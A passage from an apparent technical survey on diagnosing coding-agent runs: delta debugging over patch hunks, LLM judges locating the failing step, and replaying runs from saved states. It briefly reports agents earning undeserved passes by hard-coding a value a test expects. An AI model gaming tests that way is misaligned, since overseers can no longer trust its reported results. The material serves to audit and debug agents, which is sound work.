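If the patch had two independent defects, with hunk 2 and hunk 7 each breaking the test alone, the search would follow the first half of the patch and end with hunk 2. Reverting that hunk would not fix the test. The investigator would then have to remove it and search the remaining seven hunks, repeating the process until the test passed.

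Some combinations will not run, for instance when one hunk calls a function that another one adds. Zeller's method treats these results as unresolved, neither a pass nor a fail, and the search is quicker if hunks that need each other stay in the same group. The search can also switch to a different failure. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a system that translates COBOL programs with a language model and uses delta debugging to shrink failing inputs. It warns that a search that distinguishes only pass from fail ignores the cause of the failure, so the reduced input may trigger a different bug. When searching hunks, the investigator should therefore count a result as a failure only if the test stops with the original error. If the test is flaky, each combination needs several test runs, since one random result can misdirect the search.

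### Finding the hunks that a pass depends on

For a passing patch, the investigator keeps removing hunks as long as the tests still pass. The remaining hunks are enough to make the tests pass. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. The coding agent SWE-agent fixed a memory leak with a patch of 21 changed lines in five hunks, but only three lines were necessary, and these matched the developers' fix. The rest came from two earlier attempts that had failed their tests and from other edits in the third, successful attempt.

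Mathai and colleagues use the transcript to shorten the search. Their method groups the edits that the agent made between two test runs and tries to remove each group whole, starting with the latest. It then tries removing all the remaining edits to one file at a time, and finally single edits. It accepts a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. This takes roughly half as many test runs as delta debugging on the hunks. On Linux kernel bugs, it removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on the scaffold. In a separate check, shortening changed the share of patches that stopped the crash and were equivalent to the developers' fixes by about one percentage point at most. They also asked a coding agent to shorten the patches. Depending on the scaffold and on what the agent received, 3.8% to 44.9% of its results were invalid, for example because the bug had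 returned or the patch had become longer.

A removable hunk may still be useful. On the kernel bugs, the method checked only with a script that reproduces the crash, so it could discard a hunk that prevents a similar crash elsewhere. That hunk may be worth keeping in the software, but it did not cause this pass. The order of removal can also affect which hunk remains. If two hunks each fix the bug, the investigator can remove either one but not both. Working backwards from the latest edit keeps the earlier hunk, even though the later one would have worked just as well.

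The method also helps with undeserved passes. In the example of the list 1, 2, 3, the pass would depend on the hunk that returns 6, and a reviewer who sees only that hunk will probably notice the trick.

### When the patch lacks something

Reverting hunks can show what broke a working behaviour, but usually not why a new feature doesn't work. In the Redis case, the fail-to-pass test fails with or without the hunk that adds the `validate` method, so no hunk is responsible. But if an agent writes a working feature and then breaks it with another hunk, removing that hunk makes the test pass.

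Most failures seem to involve something missing or wrong in the new behaviour. Across the ten agents in *FEATUREARC*, 71.5% of runs failed the final check of the whole feature, but only 11.1% failed a test of behaviour that existed before the task. So in roughly five failures out of six, the agent had broken no old behaviour that the tests covered. But agents sometimes break features they built themselves. Feng and colleagues kept checking requirements that had worked at an earlier stage, and 11.4% of them failed a later check. Delta debugging can still help in these cases if the search starts from the last version that worked instead of the base commit.

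When the agent's patch lacks a feature, the investigator needs a *corrective patch*, which is a further edit on top of the agent's patch that adds what is missing. Wang and colleagues built one for each of 188 failed runs and required each to pass all the evaluation's tests and meet the task statement. In the Redis case, the corrective patch could add a `validate` method to the top-level `cache` section that calls the agent's method. The test passes with this addition, which shows that the agent's method was sound and the defect was the missing call.

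A corrective patch should stay close to the agent's design and be as small as possible. The investigator can shrink it as before, by removing parts while the tests still pass. A developer's reference patch is a poor substitute because it solves the task in another way, so most of its differences from the agent's patch may have nothing to do with the failure.

There may still be several reasonable corrections. Another would move the Redis check into the top-level section and delete the agent's method, which treats the method as misplaced rather than incomplete. Both corrections trace back to the false claim about the loader, but in a larger patch two corrections could trace back to different steps. A correction can also reveal a bad test. If it only renames a function to `get_annotation`, the agent's code was already correct.

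### From the lines to the steps

To find the step that wrote a line, the investigator needs the state of the repository after every step. If the scaffold did not save these snapshots, the investigator can often rebuild them from the transcript. Mathai and colleagues convert every edit, whether made with an editing tool or a shell command such as `sed`, into a file name and the text before and after the edit. They then replay all the edits in order, including those the agent undid, and keep the ones that survive into the final patch.

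The last step that changed a line is not always the step that wrote it. If the agent ran an automatic formatter at step 50, a simple comparison would assign every reformatted line to that step. Deleted lines also need care, because they leave no trace in the final files. Comparing the last snapshot with the patch the agent submitted can also reveal errors. In a run on the music server Navidrome, Qwen3.6 wrote part of its submitted patch by hand. It declared 77 lines for a new file that had 81, so the submitted file was cut short and the build failed. The complete file had compiled in the agent's environment. The failure came from the step that wrote the patch file, which studying the Go code would not reveal.

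The investigator can also run the failing test on each snapshot to see at which step the result changed, again without calling the model. For a passing run, the same procedure shows when the feature first worked. It is safer to test every snapshot that differs from the one before than to search the history by repeatedly halving it, as developers often do. Halving is reliable only if the result changes once, and an agent may break a function, repair it and break it again.

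The investigator works backwards from the step that wrote the defect to the decision behind it. Li and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed procedure for this. The annotator starts from the output of the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, asks which earlier decision led to that step, and repeats the question until the preceding steps contain no error or the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions. In the Redis case, the procedure leads from the uncalled method at step 4 to the claim about the loader at step 3. It ends there because opening the loader's source code at step 2 was not a mistake.

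Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of these runs and agreed on the final step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, especially as the annotators also had the reference solution and could use the execution environment. But their agreement doesn't establish that the step they named caused the outcome.

The decision can come long before the edit. In another Navidrome run, Qwen3.6 said in the first of 63 steps, before running any commands, that it would add a parameter to a cache key. It had taken this plan from the task statement and carried it out in a later step. Defects can also carry over from one stage to later ones. In *FEATUREARC*, 72.9% of failed later stages involved a defect from an earlier stage, and that defect explained the whole failure in 47.1%.

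An agent sometimes makes the right decision but carries it out incorrectly. In a run on the library catalogue Open Library, DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move a group of functions, including `solr_update`, into a new module. It deleted `solr_update` from the old module but never added it to the new one, so the test files could not import it. Tracing backward from the failure would lead to the plan, which had no error, so the step to fix is the one that wrote the new module.

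## Shortlisting suspect steps from the transcript

Tracing a defect back from the patch sometimes leads to one step, but it can also leave several suspects, and replaying them all is expensive. Reading the transcript costs much less, especially if a language model does it, so it is a sensible way to choose which steps to replay. But the reader's answer is only a hypothesis, and researchers have mostly measured how often a model's hypotheses agree with those of careful human readers.

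### Three ways to search a log

The Who&When dataset of Zhang and colleagues contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of these systems except Magentic-One. Three experts divided the failures among themselves and named the responsible agent and the decisive step for each. When they first voted on the labels that another expert was unsure of, they disagreed in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on the pair. They discussed every uncertain label until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

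Zhang and colleagues then tested three procedures with GPT-4o as the judge:

- **Whole log.** The judge reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

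Reading the whole log was the best way to find the responsible agent, and it was correct 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was the best way to find the decisive step, but it was correct only about 14% of the time. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task. Choosing a step at random would be correct 11.6% of the time, averaged in the same way. When a single agent does all the work, as in the Redis case, only the step has to be found, so the 14% figure is the relevant one. Accuracy was lower on long logs. The step-by-step procedure found 7.9% of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's logs, and all three procedures came close to zero on logs of more than 92 steps.

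Those results date from 2025, and newer models do better. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) ran the same procedures with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on failed coding runs averaging 52 steps. Reading the whole log found the labelled step in 24.5% of runs, reading step by step in 22.6%, and binary search in 11.8%.

Binary search probably does badly because the judge cannot undo a wrong choice. A run of 52 steps requires about six choices, so a judge that makes each one correctly 70% of the time would find the right step in only

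$$0.7^6\approx 0.12$$

of the runs. The step-by-step procedure has a different weakness. It stops at the first apparent mistake, and coding runs contain many mistakes that do no harm.

### Starting from the failing test

TrajAudit itself is a tool for coding runs, and it begins with the failing test, as a programmer would. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the test code and the error message, and guesses which phase of the work went wrong, such as finding the right code or writing the patch.
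2. A filter hides the observations in the transcript, except those that contain a code change or a word such as "exception" or "fail". On average, it hides the observations of 94.6% of the steps but leaves the agent's reasoning and actions visible.
3. An investigator agent reads the shortened transcript together with the guess. It can reopen any hidden observation, and in practice it reopens about a fifth of them. It then names a step and explains its choice.

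In the Redis case, the investigator would learn from the test that the loader accepted an invalid file. The investigator could then reopen the loader's source code from step 2 and see that it contradicts the claim in step 3.

Wang, Xie and Huo tested the tool on RootSE, a set of 102 failed runs by four coding agents. They started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous task descriptions or tests for unstated requirements. Of the 364 that remained, they kept only those with one failing test, because several failing tests can reflect several separate mistakes. This last filter makes the labels clearer, but it leaves out many of the hardest runs to explain.

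Two annotators independently labelled the decisive steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. To check the labels, they wrote corrections for the labelled steps in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue from there, and all 30 runs passed. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, although an earlier correction might also have worked. Wang, Xie and Huo report no placebo replays, so some of the runs might have passed without the corrections.

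With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit identified the labelled step in 52.0% of runs, while the two best older methods, TRAIL and FAMAS, each reached 30.4%. TRAIL gives a model the whole transcript and a list of error types, and FAMAS compares several runs of the same task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, TrajAudit's accuracy rose to 55.9%. Removing only TrajAudit's initial guess from the test lowered its accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 34.3%, and removing only its filter lowered it to 38.2%.

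The tool's accuracy was slightly lower with a reference patch (49.0%) than without one. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that the patch directs attention to the changed code and away from earlier planning mistakes.

When TrajAudit named the wrong step, that step came after the labelled one 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. Its accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the model, when the decisive step was in the first fifth of the run, and 54% to 57% when it was near the middle. An early misunderstanding often stays invisible until the agent acts on it, and TrajAudit tends to select the action. In the Redis case, it might therefore name step 4, where the false belief first appears as code. An investigator who gets such an answer should also look at the reasoning before that step.

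### Searching a tree of states

CodeTracer, by Li and colleagues, shortens the transcript in another way. It converts the scaffold's log into a standard list of steps, writing a new parser if it has none for that format. It then arranges the steps in a tree, with a short summary of each. Steps that only inspect the project stay under the current state, while a step that changes the code or the environment opens a new state below it. A model uses the tree to find suspicious regions, reads selected steps in full, and identifies the earliest stage responsible for the failure and the faulty steps in it.

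In the Redis run, steps 1 to 3 would stay under the initial state, and step 4 would start a new one. CodeTracer's instructions reserve the label "incorrect" for wrong actions that change something. Step 3 only opened a file, so the tool would probably label the edit at step 4 incorrect, even though the false claim came earlier.

Li and colleagues tested CodeTracer on CodeTraceBench, which has about 3,300 labelled runs from four scaffolds and five models. They selected long runs with a clear chain of errors and enough evidence in the transcript, so ordinary failures may be harder to diagnose. Since a run can have several faulty steps, they measured *precision*, the share of the tool's suspects that the annotators had also marked, and *recall*, the share of the annotators' steps that the tool found. F1 combines the two:

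$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

With GPT-5, the tool had a precision of 45.0%, a recall of 51.5% and an F1 of 48.0%. When GPT-5 read the log without the tool, its F1 was 18.8% and it used almost twice as many tokens. Most of the gain came from the tree. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tool's recall was slightly higher at 54.9%, but its precision fell to 40.5%. With both models, the annotators had not marked more than half of the tool's suspects, and the tool missed nearly half of the steps they had marked.

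These scores are not comparable with TrajAudit's 52.0%, which is the share of runs in which a single answer was exactly right. The size of CodeTracer's improvement is also uncertain. Its F1 is 27 to 29 points higher than a simplified version's in the main results, but only 1.2 to 5.1 points higher in an appendix, depending on the length of the run. The appendix does not explain the difference.

The benchmark also covers passing runs, in which the annotators marked redundant steps, such as rereading a file, and attempts that the agent later undid. Someone investigating why a run passed can set these steps aside at first, although the agent may have later used something it learned from an undone attempt.

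### Training a model on labelled mistakes

Another approach is to train a model to find mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TRAVERSE and a small model called Scout for this purpose. TRAVERSE has 1,423 runs, including 600 from software engineering. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, if there was one. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. Two annotators agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73.

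The first mistake may not be the decisive step, because the agent can recover from it. In the larger collection that the benchmark comes from, annotators marked a mistake in 44% of the successful software-engineering runs and could point to no single mistake in half of the failed ones. A tool that looks for the first mistake can therefore pick a step that did no lasting harm, and many failed runs contain no single mistake for it to find.

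Rahman and colleagues tested six recent models as judges on TRAVERSE. On the software-engineering runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding the exact first mistake 26.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for GPT-5.5 and 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 did best at 32.3%. The judges read each run in one pass, without output from the evaluation's tests, and also had to decide whether it contained a mistake at all. About two in five of the software-engineering runs that GPT-5.5 flagged contained no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the runs that did contain one.

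The 26.8% is close to the 24.5% that a judge scored on RootSE by reading the whole log, though the two benchmarks use different labels. So a single reading by a strong model finds the exact step in roughly a quarter of coding runs. TrajAudit's higher score seems to depend on using the test output and searching selectively.

Scout is based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest of the judges have. Rahman and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels for each run and had it write an explanation for every step. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. It then wrote its own and received a reward according to how well its labels matched the annotators'. For a run with mistakes, the reward was

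$$r=0.7\,R_c R_i+0.3\,v,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labelled incorrect, and $v$ is 1 if it recognized that the run contained a mistake and 0 otherwise.

The product matters because most steps are correct. If 3 of a run's 30 steps are wrong, a model that labels every step as correct has $R_c=1$ and $R_i=0$. The average of the two would be 0.5 even though the model finds no mistakes, but the product is 0. A model that finds two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags three correct steps has a product of 0.59 and a total reward of about 0.71.

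Rahman and colleagues state that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than the large judges, but their results tables give localization scores only for the judges. The published results for Scout are for choosing the best of several runs of the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, the runs it chose passed 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 90.2% and 81.8%. These results suggest that Scout can tell good runs from bad ones fairly well, but they don't show that it can find the step where a run went wrong.

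### Rule checks and imagined alternatives

Barke and colleagues give their judge more evidence by checking the run against explicit rules. Their tool, AGENTRX, derives some rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools and any written policy, and others from the task and the run so far. Each rule specifies when it applies and what test the step must pass. For example, when an agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, a rule checks that number against the options listed in the tool's output. Code checks rules of this kind, and a language model checks those that require interpretation. The judge receives a list of violations with the evidence for each, then names the critical failure step.

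A suitable rule for the Redis run would be that whenever the agent says existing code will call a new method, the source code must contain that call. Step 3 would violate this rule. The judge may still dismiss a violation, since breaking a rule doesn't always affect the result. Barke and colleagues report that AGENTRX improves step localization by an average of 75% over earlier work, a relative gain that would raise an accuracy of 20% to 35%. Their 170 test runs include some software development, but also retail tasks, cloud incidents and web searches, so the gain for coding agents alone may be different.

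*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) prompts a model to infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a small correction to one step, and describe how the run would have continued. These are the usual steps in counterfactual reasoning, and they can help a judge discard errors that had no consequences.

But the judge writes the continuation itself. The agent never receives the corrected step, and no code or tests run. For the Redis run, a judge would probably predict that an agent that understood the loader correctly would put the check in the right place and pass. The actual agent might still make another mistake, or the patch might have a second defect that the judge missed. In the earlier study of faulty claims, when several claims contributed to a failure, correcting one usually led the agent to fix the linked defect but still fail the task. In those cases, a judge that predicted the fix and concluded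 that the run would pass would usually have been wrong. A single imagined continuation also cannot provide a pass rate.

### How many steps to keep

An investigator who plans to replay the suspect steps can accept a few wrong ones, as long as the right step is among them. Several studies therefore also count an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the labeled step. Such an answer gives a shortlist of up to seven consecutive steps.

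| Method and model | Test runs | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One only | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One only | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Whole log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RootSE | 24.5% | 52.0% |
| TrajAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RootSE | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| TrajAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro | RootSE | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Whole log, Gemini 3.1 Pro | TRAVERSE, software engineering | 26.8% | 45.8% |
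| Whole log, GPT-5.5 | TRAVERSE, software engineering | 21.9% | 48.7% |

On RootSE, a seven-step window centred on TrajAudit's answer contains the labelled step in about two-thirds of runs. It covers only about 14% of an average run, so checking it takes much less work than reading the whole run. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the six extra steps raise the success rate by only 13.7 percentage points over checking TrajAudit's answer alone, because many of its wrong answers are much further from the labelled step. Those answers mostly come after the labelled step, so a window that extends further back than forward would probably do better, but the published scores cover only symmetrical windows.

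Asking a second method is more efficient. Wang, Xie and Huo report how many runs each older method diagnosed correctly when TrajAudit did not. TrajAudit was right in 53 of the 102 runs, and the step-by-step procedure was right in 12 of the others. A shortlist of only two steps, one from each, would thus have contained the labelled step in

$$\frac{53+12}{102}\approx 64\%$$

of the runs, nearly as many as the seven-step window. If the investigator replays each candidate ten times, that means 20 continuations instead of 70. The step-by-step procedure is expensive to run, however, at about 306,000 tokens per transcript compared with 138,000 for TrajAudit.

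Adding the answers of the other four methods, making at most six candidates in total, would raise the share of runs whose shortlist includes the labelled step to between 64% and 85%. The exact value depends on how often those methods were right about the same runs, which the paper does not report. On RootSE, two well-chosen candidates are enough in most cases, but even six would miss the labelled step in at least 15% of runs. No comparable estimate is available for runs with several failing tests, which RootSE excludes. If replaying the whole shortlist changes nothing, the investigator should extend it towards the start of the run and consider that the failure may have no single decisive step.

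## Restoring a run at a chosen step so that it can be replayed

To test a suspect step, an investigator has to restore the run to its exact state just before that step. In the Redis case, that is the state after step 2, with the loader's source code in the conversation and no `validate` method in the repository. The transcript alone is not enough for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, wanted to restart failed multi-agent runs from the middle, but the published Who&When logs contain only messages, so they had to collect new runs and save the state at every step.

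### What to save

Part of the state is the model's input, which Shah defines as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the full message history. If the scaffold shortened old observations to save space, the investigator needs the shortened text, because that is what the model received.

The rest is the environment, which *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' containers, divides into the file system, including installed packages, and the memory of running processes. The scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands undo changes by resetting the repository with Git, which restores the files but not the processes. Suppose an agent starts a web server at step 20 and the server loads an edit made at step 30. If the investigator resets only the files to step 25, the server keeps running code that is no longer on the disk. Tools such as CRIU avoid this. According to *Planarian* (2026),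 CRIU saves a process and all its descendants, with their memory, open files and network connections.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions and messages, exactly as sent | The model decides from different information |
| Model version and sampling settings | The new actions come from a different distribution |
| Files and installed packages | The history mentions edits that don't exist, or the tests use another version of a library |
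| Running processes | A server runs code from a later step |
| Clock and state of random-number generators | Tests that depend on the date or on random data give new results |
| Network responses | A download returns a newer file |

### The procedure

1. **Save.** After every step of the original run, take a snapshot of the container and store the conversation under the same step number.
2. **Restore.** To replay step *k*, create a new container from the snapshot taken after step *k* − 1. Each continuation needs its own container.
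3. **Feed back the history.** Give the model the recorded conversation up to step *k* − 1, word for word. The model does not generate any of it again.
4. **Compare.** Check that the files, processes and conversation match the saved ones. For files, a digest is enough, which is a short code that changes if the contents change. Stop if anything differs.
5. **Continue.** Resample or correct step *k*, let the agent finish in the restored container, and run the evaluation's tests on the new patch.

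If nobody saved snapshots, the investigator can start a fresh container at the base commit and rerun the recorded actions in order. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching models partway through a run, repeated 11,702 actions this way. Only one ended with a different return code, the number that shows whether a command succeeded.

A return code is a weak check, though, because a command can succeed and still print different output. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also compared the printed output and the state of the file system, and only 70 of 94 SWE-bench runs replayed exactly. The median first mismatch came at step 17. It was almost always in the output of a command that prints values that change each time it runs, and the files still matched. The study dropped these runs because continuing from a different state would measure a different history. An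 auditor who has to explain a particular run can't drop it, but can keep the recorded output in the conversation as long as the files match and the changed value had no effect on later work.

The comparison can be more or less strict, which affects how many discrepancies it finds. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under a strict comparison, two ways of rebuilding a run differed by 26 cases. Comparing only the final database and the test result left four known discrepancies and one unmeasured case. The looser comparison isn't necessarily better, because it leaves out parts of the state that matter once the agent continues.

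Even an exact restoration does not guarantee that the failure will happen again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replayed 536 failed multi-agent cases three times each, stopping a replay whenever a request did not match the record. All 1,608 restored histories were exact, but some replays did not fail. The variation could come from the resampled step, from later steps or from state outside the replay.

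### Why a model can answer differently at temperature zero

The repeated benchmark runs of Bjarnason and colleagues varied even at temperature zero, although a model then always picks the most probable token. The variation starts with rounding, which depends on the order of additions. For example, a computer gets

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1.$$

A model can answer the same request differently depending on how busy the server is. The server processes requests together in batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified this cause and showed that the common explanation, that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The same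 matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, such kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

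Developers adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, in the same month. vLLM, another such program, now has one too. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that these modes do not cover everything a server varies. One of their tests is relevant to replay because the server generates the model's text one token at a time during the original run, but may read the same text as one long input during a replay. With a Llama model, one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode gave identical numbers in only 3 of 384 comparisons, while another configuration and vLLM's mode matched in all 384. With a Gemma model, every deterministic configuration of both programs had mismatches. A tiny numerical difference changes the text only when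 two tokens are almost equally probable, but a run of 70 steps has many points where that could happen. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

Speed was the other obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a case in which a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. Newer systems reduce the slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but holds the batch shape constant, and *CoRun* (2026) does something similar through padding and scheduling. An investigator who runs an open model can use these methods, but with a hosted model the provider decides whether to use them.

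### How often the original action recurs

The investigator should measure how much replays vary, even though attribution does not require them to be identical. Shah reports an *action-match rate* for this reason. The investigator restores the run to just before step *k*, reruns the step several times without changes, and counts how often the agent repeats the original action. The report should also define what counts as the same action, since two different commands can read the same file.

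The rate helps to tell a habit from a slip, and it can also expose a faulty restoration. An action with a 30% chance of being drawn would be absent from 20 independent redraws with probability

$$0.7^{20}\approx 0.0008,$$

so either the action was unusual or the model is not in the state it was in before. A local model makes a sharper check possible. Shah observed that a model which handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly, so any mismatch there points to an error in the restored state.

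A match at one step is little evidence that the rest of the run will match. *The Replay Gap* included control branches that were restored at an early step and continued with the same model. It measured how much their actions differed from the original ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the full-difficulty tasks, the difference averaged 0.63 for the smaller of two models and 0.19 for the larger. Without a placebo branch like these for comparison, a changed continuation is therefore weak evidence that an intervention had an effect.

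### Recorded results and fresh ones

A replay can take its observations from the record or execute the tools again. Before step *k*, it should use the record, because the aim is to reproduce what the agent saw. After step *k*, the record quickly becomes misleading. For example, a corrected Redis agent might put its check in the top-level section and then run the same test command as before. The record would show a pass, but that result came from testing the old code. If the agent runs a new command, the record has no result for it, and if a language model invents one, the investigator is again imagining the continuation.

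A problem with fresh execution is that the world may have changed since the original run. A package server may offer a newer library, or a certificate may have expired. If the original run failed in March and a corrected continuation passes in October, the newer library could be the reason. The investigator can guard against this by running the placebo and corrected continuations at the same time and in the same environment, then comparing the two groups with each other.

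For coding runs, it is usually best to rerun local commands and to use the recorded responses for network requests that exactly match recorded ones. A request with no match should stop the replay or at least appear in the results.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

Restoring a container does not undo what the agent did outside it. If the agent pushed a commit, posted a comment or wrote to a shared database, the change is still there, and each continuation may repeat it. *Planarian* notes that commercial sandboxes such as Daytona and E2B leave remote state out of their snapshots. Its own design can connect to databases that support branching, so that each continuation gets a separate copy of the data. Shah avoids the problem by using simulated tools and treats real side effects as out of scope. An email can't be branched, so the investigator has to replace the tool that sends it with a simulated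 one.

The provider may also have withdrawn the model version used in the original run. The investigator can continue with another model, but the pass rate then describes that model. In *The Replay Gap*, switching between the two models at an early step raised the average departure from the original actions from 0.63 to 0.93 in one direction and from 0.19 to 0.91 in the other. A direct successor might behave more like the original, but the investigator could not verify this without the old version. With an open model, the investigator can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the serving software.

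If a provider shows only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the investigator cannot feed the full text back during a replay. This matters only if the model sees its earlier reasoning again at later steps, because the replayed model then decides with less information than the original had. In the Redis case, an investigator who could see only a summary could still resample step 3, but could not replace the false sentence in it.

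### A working example: SWE-Trail

*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restores coding runs on a large scale. It does this to collect training data rather than to find causes, but an investigator needs the same mechanism. The runs take place in a sandbox with no network access, which removes most side effects and downloads that could change between runs.

When a run reaches a state that earlier attempts suggest is important, the system saves the conversation, the workspace and some runtime data as a checkpoint. The model then proposes eight next actions. The system keeps the first as the default, picks at most one alternative, and restores two separate workspaces from the checkpoint. Before either action runs, the system checks that the conversations and the workspace digests are identical. Each branch then continues for two observations, and a language model that doesn't know which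 branch is the default compares them. The run continues from the better branch, or from the default if there is no clear winner or a restoration fails.

One task came from schemars, a Rust library. All five earlier attempts had made a one-line edit, left it untested, and failed. In a new run, the default action after the edit was to keep reading files, while the alternative was to run two test suites. The system chose the alternative, and the final patch passed.

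Across 1,500 runs, the system sampled eight proposals for the next action at each of 1,147 checkpoints. The proposals included at least two distinct actions at 1,030 checkpoints (about 90%), which shows how often an agent has more than one plausible next action. Both branches ran successfully in 968 of these cases, so branching from a checkpoint is practical for ordinary coding tasks. A version that drew all eight proposals at the same temperature of 0.7 found distinct actions equally often.

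These comparisons don't show which step made the code pass or fail, because only one branch continues to the end. In the schemars run, nobody knows whether the branch where the agent kept reading would also have passed. To find out, an investigator would have to finish both branches many times and run the evaluation's tests on every patch.

### What it costs

Suppose an investigator replays each of a run's 70 steps 20 times. This takes 70 × 20 = 1,400 partial runs. A continuation from step 1 has 70 steps and one from step 70 has only one, so the average is 35.5 if the new runs are as long as the original:

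$$1{,}400\times 35.5=49{,}700 \text{ steps},$$

or as many as 710 complete runs. Five shortlisted steps, spread evenly over the run, need 100 continuations and about 3,550 steps.

Placebos reduce the number of runs that a shortlist saves. In a full scan, the redraws of each step can also serve as the placebo for the step before. For example, the redraws of step 11 start from the state reached by keeping the original action at step 10. With a shortlist, the investigator usually has to run the placebos separately.

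| Plan | Continuations | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 steps | 1,400 | 49,700 | 1.3 billion |
| Five steps, no placebo | 100 | 3,550 | 96 million |
| Five steps with placebos | 200 | 7,000 | 190 million |

The token figures assume 27,000 tokens per step, the average for the ordinary part of SWE-Trail's runs. Those runs had about 40 actions each. A 70-step run would probably use more tokens per step because the model rereads a longer history each time, although providers often charge less for text their servers have already processed. With placebos, the shortlist uses about a seventh as many tokens as the full scan.

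## Resampling a step to measure how much the outcome depends on it

The simplest experiment on a restored run is to have the same model repeat the same step many times, let each continuation finish, and count how many pass. The investigator can do this without knowing what the agent should have done.

### Five ways to intervene

Shah built Causal Agent Replay, a tool for such experiments, in June 2026. It treats a run as a *structural causal model*, a set of variables, each with a rule for how it depends on earlier ones.

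At step *k*, the model receives the input $s_k$ and samples an action $a_k$ from the distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$. The environment then returns the observation $o_k$. When the run ends, a user-supplied function assigns it a score *y* between 0 and 1. For a coding run, *y* can be 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails.

An intervention overrides the rule for one variable. The tool offers five kinds:

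| Operation | What changes | Example at step 3 of the Redis run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, except that the model draws the action again | The agent decides again what the loader does |
| Action | The investigator dictates the action | The agent states correctly that the loader skips nested settings |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool's result | The file it opens contains a comment about the loader |
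| Context | The investigator edits the history | The task statement mentions how the loader works |
| Policy | Another model takes over | A stronger model continues from step 3 |

Resampling adds nothing new to the run, so it shows what this agent usually does from this point. Shah therefore calls it the null intervention and bases attribution on it. In the last four operations, the investigator adds something to the run, and the result depends on what is added.

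Drawing only actions that differ from the original can change the measured pass rate. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents this way, restoring a run at selected steps and excluding the original action from the redraws. Suppose the Redis agent makes its false claim in half of all redraws, and passes 15% of the time after the false claim and 95% of the time after a true one. Ordinary resampling, which allows the agent to repeat its mistake, then gives a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 55%. If the investigator rules out the false claim, the rate is 95%.

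### The estimate and its uncertainty

For each step *k*, the investigator keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws step *k*, and lets the agent finish *K* times. If *x* of the continuations pass, the estimated pass rate is $\hat p=x/K$. Shah counts bad outcomes instead, which amounts to the same thing, and reports a Wilson interval. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this is

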